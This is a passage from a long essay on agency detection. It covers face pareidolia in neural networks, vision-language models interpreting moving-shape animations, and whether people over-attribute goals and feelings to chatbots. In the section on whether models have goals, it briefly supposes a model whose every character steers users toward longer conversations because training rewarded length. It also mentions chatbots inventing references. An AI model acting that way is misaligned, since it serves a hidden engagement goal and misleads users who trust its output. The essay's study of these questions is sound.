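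The argument about boundaries is stronger. Compression can be used to choose between descriptions of the same data, but not to decide which data to collect. A learner predicting the next minute of a blind man's walk will do well to treat the man and his stick as one thing, because they move together and the tip of the stick determines where he steps. A learner predicting the next ten years will separate them, because he will replace the stick several times. Both are accurate about what they have to predict.

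So whether something counts as an agent depends on a frame, but much of the frame is no longer arbitrary once we fix the observations and the period to predict. Observers can convert a passenger's speed relative to a train into speed relative to the ground, but Abel and colleagues give no comparable rule for converting judgments about agency between frames. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to future work.

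### Where people and the learner would part

An accurate learner would almost certainly treat a leopard as an agent and put the boundary at its skin. Assuming that the leopard has a goal makes its behavior shorter to describe. The leopard also adapts when its actions stop working, and it leaves many reliable signs that fit together. People should agree with the learner about most animals and other people, because they see them clearly and for long enough to predict what they will do.

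Boundaries are harder to draw for colonies and packs. Dennett cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's observation that a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater treats a patch of ground as containing a certain amount of ant. People usually pick out individual ants. A learner that had to predict where a colony would forage next week would probably do better by assigning one goal to the whole colony, and would have no reason to prefer human-sized bodies. To predict what an injured ant would do, it would need to consider that ant individually.

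A learner with a microscope would certainly notice bacteria, which people overlooked for a long time, but it might place them near the thermostat. Many bacteria find food by turning less often while the food gets more concentrated, and this short rule may describe their movements about as briefly as a goal does. Bacteria may therefore not be a clear case of disagreement between the learner and people. Better instruments give a learner more candidates for agency, but it will reclassify some of them as devices as it learns more about their mechanisms.

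The learner would differ from the villagers about storms only if it knew more than they did. Once it had the barometer, it would stop believing in the god, whereas a villager with other reasons to believe might use the barometer and still believe.

People and an accurate learner may disagree most clearly about simple things that seem to have a purpose. Orseau and colleagues admit it is tempting to say that their wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", although its turning rule describes its path in less than half the bits used by a description based on a goal. They suggest comparing their formula with human judgements but did not do so. An experimenter could show people these paths, ask whether the triangle has a goal, then tell them the rule and ask again. If people stop seeing a goal once they learn the rule, they were judging as the formula does, but with less information. If they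 still see a goal when the rule predicts every move, they are seeing an agent that an accurate learner would leave out.

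## Do trained neural networks see agents where people do?

A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the program does well at a goal that researchers have chosen, such as naming the object in a photograph. Networks have no evolutionary history of avoiding predators, so if they make the same mistakes about agents as people do, such a history isn't necessary for those mistakes, although it may still have caused them in people.

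### Five thousand illusory faces

Most of the evidence concerns face pareidolia, seeing faces in objects. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected 5,000 pictures of it. They searched a huge set of captioned web images for phrases such as "accidental faces", and one annotator then discarded pictures of real people and animals, drew boxes around the illusory faces and judged 47% of these faces to be accidental. Somebody had apparently designed many of the others to look like faces, so, as with the 1944 film, seeing one there isn't simply a mistake.

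The researchers tested RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on photographs in which people had marked human faces, then trained it further on different kinds of face. They scored it by average precision, which combines the share of the annotator's faces that the detector finds with the share of its detections that match one of those faces, across all thresholds for reporting a face.

| Extra training | Smaller version | Larger version |
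|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Illusory and animal faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues say that training on animal faces closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That holds for the larger version of the detector, but in the smaller version it closed only 29% of the gap.

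The detector clearly fell far short of people, but it's hard to say by how much because nobody tested people on these pictures. Each picture is in the collection because one person saw a face in it. The annotator rated 31% of the faces as hard to spot, and other people might have missed some of those.

Hamilton and colleagues also asked why people don't see faces everywhere. In one of their models, a face has four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If each kind of feature turns up at random, λ times per region on average, the chance of a face is

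λ⁴ × e^(−16λ)

This is highest when λ is 1/4, at about one in 14,000. It falls to one in 360,000 when λ is 0.05, because there are too few features. It falls to one in nine million when λ is 1, because there are too many wrong ones. So a blank wall and a gravel path should both produce few faces.

To test this, they asked 14 people to count the faces in pictures of random noise, which ranged from large smooth blobs to fine grain. People reported the most faces in noise between these extremes, and so did the detectors after their extra training. They told participants that there were no correct answers and that anything that felt like a face counted, so the experiment measured what people could see in the noise, not what they believed was there.

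### Telling faces apart and naming objects

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five networks of the same design on different tasks. Some learned to tell 1,714 people apart by their faces, some to sort objects into 423 categories, and some a combination. None trained on illusory faces.

The researchers then used the 96 pictures from Wardle and colleagues' brain study, which showed real faces, illusory faces and matching objects. For each of the 4,560 pairs of pictures, they calculated how differently a network responded to the two, and how differently the brain did at each moment. They correlated the network's differences with the brain's to measure how similarly the two group the pictures. They also covered parts of each illusory face in turn to find out which parts made the network more likely to answer "face".

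| What the network learned | Highest correlation with the brain | Share of the "eyes" that counted towards "face" |
|---|---|---|
| To name objects and identify people | 0.13 | 72% |
| To name objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 52% |
| To name objects | 0.14 | 42% |
| To identify people and detect objects | 0.07 | 48% |
| To identify people | 0.08 | 46% |

Networks trained only to identify people hardly treated illusory faces as similar to real ones. Training a network to name objects made it treat the two as similar, even though it had no category for faces, but many of its training photographs included people. Only the network trained on both tasks relied heavily on the eyes, as people do.

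The correlations are low, and they are weak evidence about the mistake itself. They peaked about 245 milliseconds after a picture appeared, by which time the brain has largely corrected its first response. In the network that learned both tasks, grouping illusory faces with real ones contributed only about a sixth as much to the match as grouping them with objects. Gupta and Dobs had expected this network to match the brain best, but it didn't.

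### Triangles and language models

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, can describe a film of moving shapes in their own words, as Heider and Simmel's students did. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine of them on 12 short animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other, while in the rest one chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. Three language models rated, from 0 to 5, how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

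The models averaged 2.3 for the clips with coaxing and deceit, and all nine scored well below the 4.3 that non-autistic people averaged on the same scale in a 2002 study. Autistic people in that study averaged 2.9. The models averaged 0.9 for the random clips, so they attributed little intention to aimless movement. They missed minds that the animators meant to portray more often than people did.

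Some of this may be a failure to see movement. The models saw each film as a grid of 16 numbered stills. When the researchers reversed the stills for four of the models, the average score for the coaxing clips hardly changed (2.65 forwards, 2.56 backwards), although the order of events largely determines what people see in such films. With a single still, the models told the coaxing and random clips apart less well, as the average fell to 1.96 for the coaxing clips and rose from 0.98 to 1.48 for the random ones. The scores are also rough, since language models gave them, whereas people rated the descriptions in the earlier study. Newer models, or models that process the film itself, may do better.

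*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) used animations in which each shape had a definite goal, so people's answers could be checked. Two hundred people correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations between the shapes, and they agreed closely with one another. SIMPLE, the computer model that got the most answers right, also came closest to people's judgements. This is some evidence that people read moving shapes accurately when the shapes have goals. Because every shape had one, the study could not test whether people also see goals in shapes that have none.

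Other tests of vision-language models have the same limitation. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) asked models to choose among three actions, such as tai chi or sitting down. Every option described a person, so a model couldn't answer that nobody was there. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) adapted an experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward on whether infants expect a reaching hand to pursue the same object. Participants watched a video and chose which of two pictures would come next. When the moving thing was animate, 75% of people chose correctly. The models' scores included 63%, 53%, 41% and 37%, and guessing would give 50%.

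### Whose categories?

If a network did answer "face" or "agent" wherever people do, that would be weak evidence that these categories exist independently of people, because the network learned them from people. RetinaFace learned from boxes that people had drawn around faces, and Gupta and Dobs's networks learned from categories that people had chosen. Even Hamilton and colleagues' pictures depend on captions in which someone had already mentioned a face. A network trained this way will often agree with people whether or not they are right. The theory of natural abstractions, by contrast, is about learners that reach a category independently.

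Language models inherit human categories more directly, though not completely. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models distinguished animate from inanimate things and adjusted when a text brought an inanimate thing to life. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared language models with patterns of brain activity that people share and found the largest differences in animacy, emotion and social meaning.

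Training without labels avoids part of the problem. In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabeled photographs to respond similarly to altered copies of one photograph and differently to different photographs. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that parts of such networks came to respond mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or words, and that disabling those parts impaired recognition of particular categories. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared the parts that respond to faces in networks trained without labels with the human brain's face area. The networks reproduced most of the preferences that Janini and Cichy tested, including those for animate things and face shapes.

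This is much better evidence that faces stand out in the world, or at least in photographs. But "words" also emerged as a category, and words are in photographs only because people wrote them. *Position* (2026) argues that training on unlabelled images still involves human supervision. People decide what to photograph, usually put it in the middle of the frame, and often photograph each other.

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trained networks on unlabelled video from cameras worn by three young children. No photographer framed the shots, though a child's home is still full of dolls and picture books. The networks developed useful high-level representations of the video's contents.

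A network trained without labels also has no "face" category, so it can't raise a false alarm until it is trained on labelled examples. Gupta and Dobs's method avoids this problem by comparing the network's responses to pictures, so the network doesn't need to name anything. They tested only networks trained with labels, and suggest trying others. Networks trained on the children's video would be good candidates, using the same 96 pictures. Even a positive result would apply only to faces, because an illusory face and a real one share a shape, while agents such as a leopard and a company share no shape that a network could learn from pictures.

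### What produces the false alarms?

If unequal penalties for the two kinds of mistake produce false alarms, they should do so by lowering the threshold for reporting a face. Average precision covers every threshold, so RetinaFace's low score means it would not have agreed well with the annotator at any threshold. Lowering the threshold would have made it detect more illusory faces, but also too many things the annotator hadn't marked as faces. Extra training on animals worked better because it changed what counted as similar to a face. The researchers changed the training pictures, not the penalty for each kind of mistake.

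Predators may still be part of the explanation. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people needed to recognise the faces of many species, some of them dangerous, and that a category of faces this broad also includes some electrical sockets. If so, predators mattered because they have faces, and the argument applies equally to prey.

A model's expectations can also produce false alarms. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, asked six models whether the faces in Hamilton and colleagues' pictures were human, animal, cartoon, alien or something else. They compared each illusory face with the same region cut into tiles and shuffled, and with a patch of its average colour. These are the percentages that LLaVA-1.5, a small and now fairly old vision-language model, called human, among 400 faces that people had not read as human:

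| Wording of the question | Illusory face | Shuffled tiles | Plain patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the categories only | 11 | 6 | 12 |
| Each category described as a kind of face | 59 | 25 | 0 |
| Also told that there may be a face-like pattern | 96 | 100 | 100 |

The last wording also counted human-like patterns as human, which could justify some "human" answers about the illusory faces but none about the plain patches. Another model, Qwen2-VL, called every plain patch human under the middle wording. When the researchers asked it to describe 20 of these patches, it described a person every time, and it gave the same description when they sent no picture. Its answers came from what it had learned about language. Similarly, people who have been led to expect faces or letters report them in about a third of pure-noise images.

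In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that a network's training goal can make it respond to noise as if the noise had structure. They showed pictures of white noise, in which every pixel is random, to networks trained without labels, and the networks' responses still formed smooth patterns across the picture. The patterns were faint in networks that had only learned to match different crops of one image, and strong in those that also had to predict hidden patches of it. The same difference appeared when networks were trained from scratch with the same data and design. A network trained to fill in missing parts learns strong expectations about images and seems to apply them even to noise.

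These patterns are waves and gradients, not faces, and Lin and colleagues call them a different kind of pareidolia. When the researchers scaled the patterns down, one network went from locating the main object in 42.5% of a standard set of photographs to locating it in 68.1%. The network produced the patterns as a side effect of learning to predict, without being rewarded for them, which is closer to Andersen's account of false alarms than to Barrett's.

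This evidence doesn't rule out that people also see false faces because missing a real face is more harmful than seeing a false one. Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same pictures and penalising one of them 200 times as heavily for missing a face as for reporting a false one. If that network came to agree with people about which sockets and coffee stains have faces, the unequal penalties would explain something that similarity doesn't. If it only reported more faces everywhere, including on blank walls, the penalty would have made it more inclined to report faces without making its mistakes any more like ours.

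## Do people see too much agency in language models?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model set up to answer whoever writes to it. Users can be wrong about whether a chatbot has goals, where its boundary lies and whether it feels anything. They hardly ever make the simplest mistake, perceiving someone where there is nothing, as in an empty forest, because they know that something is there.

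### Talk as a cue

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, apply hyperactive agency detection to chatbots. In Andersen's virtual forest experiment, mist and the expectation of company both made people report more beings. Reinecke and colleagues compare the mist to most people's uncertainty about what language models are. Their example of expectation is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient. He asked it questions that assumed it was, so its answers may only have confirmed what he believed.

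They also point out that conversation is a strong cue even for babies. In one experiment, an adult talked to a box covered in brown fur, and the box replied in beeps. When the box turned, babies of 12 to 13 months looked in the same direction, as they would follow a person's gaze. Babies don't do this with inanimate objects.

Reinecke and colleagues collected no data of their own. Mistaking a rustle in the grass for a predator is a poor model for how people see chatbots. The argument about predators works only if missing a predator is far worse than a false alarm. With chatbots, Reinecke and colleagues worry mainly about false alarms, because students who think a chatbot has a mind may trust the references it invents.

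*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) offers a theory that doesn't depend on missing an agent being worse than seeing one that isn't there. Throughout human evolution, she argues, anything that talked fluently, replied promptly and followed the conversation was a living body that could be hurt. Masks, puppets, letters and recordings separate some of these signs from the body, but there is a person behind each of them. Language models are the first things to produce all the signs together without a person behind them, so people respond to them as agents, even if they know that the system has no mind.

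HADD is supposed to react to slight evidence, but a chatbot supplies evidence that used to be almost conclusive. On Macrine's theory, chatbot users are like the observer who keeps using a rule in town that worked well in the forest. Their threshold for judging something to be an agent may be sensible, but the cue they rely on is no longer good evidence of one.

Her most distinctive claim is that people's responses follow the cues regardless of what they believe about the system. To test it, she proposes giving people one of two chatbots that run on the same model. One only writes, while the other also has a voice and calls itself "I". All participants first agree that neither has an inner life. If she is right, both groups will give the same answer when asked whether their chatbot has a mind, but those with the talking one will confide in it more, excuse its errors more readily and trust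 its advice more.

### Cues, beliefs and behaviour

Macrine reports no results from this experiment, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use an imitation language model that responded either in text alone or in both text and speech. According to Macrine, the voice made the system seem more human and its information seem more accurate, while the system's use of "I" had mixed effects on trust.

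In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, telling 2,400 people in six countries that they were talking to a language model. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its speed and was warm and curious about the user. The plainest version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points more humanlike than the plainest on a five-point scale, but not significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent. The difference in humanlike ratings was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

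This supports Macrine's claim that cues affect people who know what they are talking to. But a chatbot that jokes and varies its pace is more like a human in those respects, so the higher rating needn't be a mistake. The steady ratings for consciousness also fit her theory, since she expects considered judgements to stay the same. The study's questionnaires can't show whether people nevertheless felt that somebody was there.

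The evidence is less kind to her claim that information makes little difference. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or showed them nothing. Nobody talked to a chatbot, so the cues were the same for all. The 470 people then rated how far language models have 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7:

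| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings, but the machine and tool videos didn't lower them. That looks like the resistance to information that Macrine predicts, although ratings of 1.62 had little room to fall. In a second study, with 604 people, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Macrine expects information not to change how much people trust a system's advice. In this study it did, although participants saw only single written answers and had no conversation with the system.

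She also predicts that people will see more agency in models as the models become more fluent, and cites a finding that frequent users of ChatGPT credit it with more experience. But crediting ChatGPT with more experience may lead people to use it more, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between heavy and light users of AI.

### Thinking without feeling

Surveys differ widely on whether people think chatbots are conscious. Before their main experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, 75% rated it conscious and 68% rated it humanlike. But when Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults in May 2024 how likely it was that any AI system had subjective experience, the median answer was 5% (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median among 582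 AI researchers was 1%.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including pleasure and pain, and asked for a probability. The other survey offered a five-point scale, and a person who had just enjoyed a chat may have taken "conscious" to mean attentive. When people in that survey described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds that people can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Still, a minority seem to believe it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey in which about 20% of American adults judged that sentient AI already exists.

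The surveys agree more about the difference between thinking and feeling. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people to compare ChatGPT with other beings. They rated its capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults, and its capacity for experience below everything except robots. In the earlier studies that *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises, people also saw less capacity for feeling in AI systems than for planning and acting. Using a chatbot for companionship may change this pattern. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, a chatbot designed as a companion, rated it far more sentient than ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT, but the two groups' ratings of moral agency hardly differed. The difference in perceived sentience may not come from using Replika, because people who already wanted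 a companion may have been more likely to choose it.

"Thinking" isn't the same as agency, however. In the video study, people's ratings of intentions and free will were grouped with their ratings of emotions, not reasoning. They rated language models fairly highly on knowing things and doing calculations, but the group that included intentions averaged 1.75 out of 7. If anything, these people may have seen too little agency.

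Their ratings could still rise as models take on more jobs. Most of the Americans Dreksler and colleagues surveyed thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, and most AI researchers disagreed. Someone who holds the public's view and then uses a competent AI therapist has a reason to conclude that it has subjective experience.

### Do the models have goals?

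Macrine's theory assumes that people respond to an agent that isn't there. She credits language models with high intelligence but "absent goal generation", and places chatbots on the same level as thermostats. A chatbot's objectives come from outside, and nothing it writes affects whether it continues to exist, whereas a bacterium acts to keep itself alive.

But Macrine's own classification of kinds of agency lists "goal-directed problem-solving" as present in language models. She denies that the goals are the system's own, but that doesn't matter under the definition of an agent used for leopards and vines. A courier who is told where to deliver a parcel still pursues a goal. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder pursues a goal that natural selection gave her, and she doesn't preserve herself by doing so. Macrine could reply that the bee belongs to a colony that maintains itself, while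 a chatbot belongs to nothing similar. That difference is real, but a user can think a model is trying to fix a program without supposing that it cares about surviving.

She also leaves out models with memory and tools, which are the ones that carry out long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, which is as far as METR's tests can reliably measure. Few jobs of that size go right the first time, and a system that notices a failure and tries something else is adjusting its behaviour to reach a goal. Length alone wouldn't make the system an agent, since a weather simulation can run for days.

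Success also depends on ability, so a weak model could be trying hard and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly off. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers of 17 centimetres when measuring is its only job, but builds towers of 16.5 centimetres in the full task. It gains 1.5 centimetres over random choice when it could have gained 2, so its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

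Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging them helped only a little. The low scores may reflect a limited ability to combine several jobs, which testing each job separately doesn't measure, rather than a lack of effort. Newer models may score differently.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, could find its way through mazes drawn in text. The model made more mistakes in bigger mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. The researchers also decoded a rough map of the maze from the network's internal activity, and the model's moves broadly agreed with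 that map.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. An observer who assumed only that the model wanted to reach the exit would have predicted these moves badly. The model may have learned from its training text that keys are worth having, and so had a goal that the experiment did not give it, or the word "key" may simply have biased its moves. Moving the key or making it harder to reach would help to distinguish these explanations.

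So a user who thinks a model is pursuing its task is often roughly right. It is much harder to say whether people are wrong to credit it with feelings. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls the basis for attributing mental states to AI one of the central open questions of cognitive science.

### Which thing is the agent?

If something in a chatbot pursues goals, it could be the trained network, a single conversation, the character in that conversation or a group of copies working together. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a typical language-model agent as a model plus a text describing its identity, often with stored records of earlier exchanges and software that turns its output into actions. The same model can appear as different characters. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Google's model Gemma introduces itself in one reply as a language model and in another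 as Lyra Silversong, an archivist who adjusts her spectacles.

Nearly all the cues that people respond to belong to the character. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could change Alex's name, informal manner and interest in the user without changing the network. The network has no voice or manner of its own, and the user never sees the thousands of other conversations it may be generating. Among human ancestors, each voice came from a single body, so it is natural to take whoever says "I" to be the agent.

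A causal test for agency would disregard how the text sounds and check what adapts when the effects of actions change. Suppose one network plays a buyer in one conversation and a seller in another, and an experimenter changes the rules so that a very low first offer ends the talks. If the buyer then opens higher to save the deal, something in that conversation is pursuing a purchase. The seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, so the network they share can't have either as its own goal, though it might have the single goal of following whatever instructions it gets. The network's weights normally don't change during a conversation, so the buyer learns of the new rule only through the text. The agent must therefore include that text as well as the network.

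The experimenter could test whether the character matters by turning the buyer into Lyra and keeping the same instructions about price. If the offers stay the same, details such as the spectacles don't affect them. If Lyra pays extra for old books, the character has brought a goal with it. A goal could also belong to the network and its training together, as a thermostat's purpose belongs to the thermostat and its designers. It would be evidence for this if every character steered users towards longer conversations until developers retrained the model without rewarding length.

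If several copies of a language model are writing a program together, the experimenter could stop one of them. If the others take over its work, the group has a goal that no single copy accounts for, as a colony does when it replaces lost foragers. But if the user wants the program as much as the copies do, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will count her as part of the agent, as it did the person with the robot.
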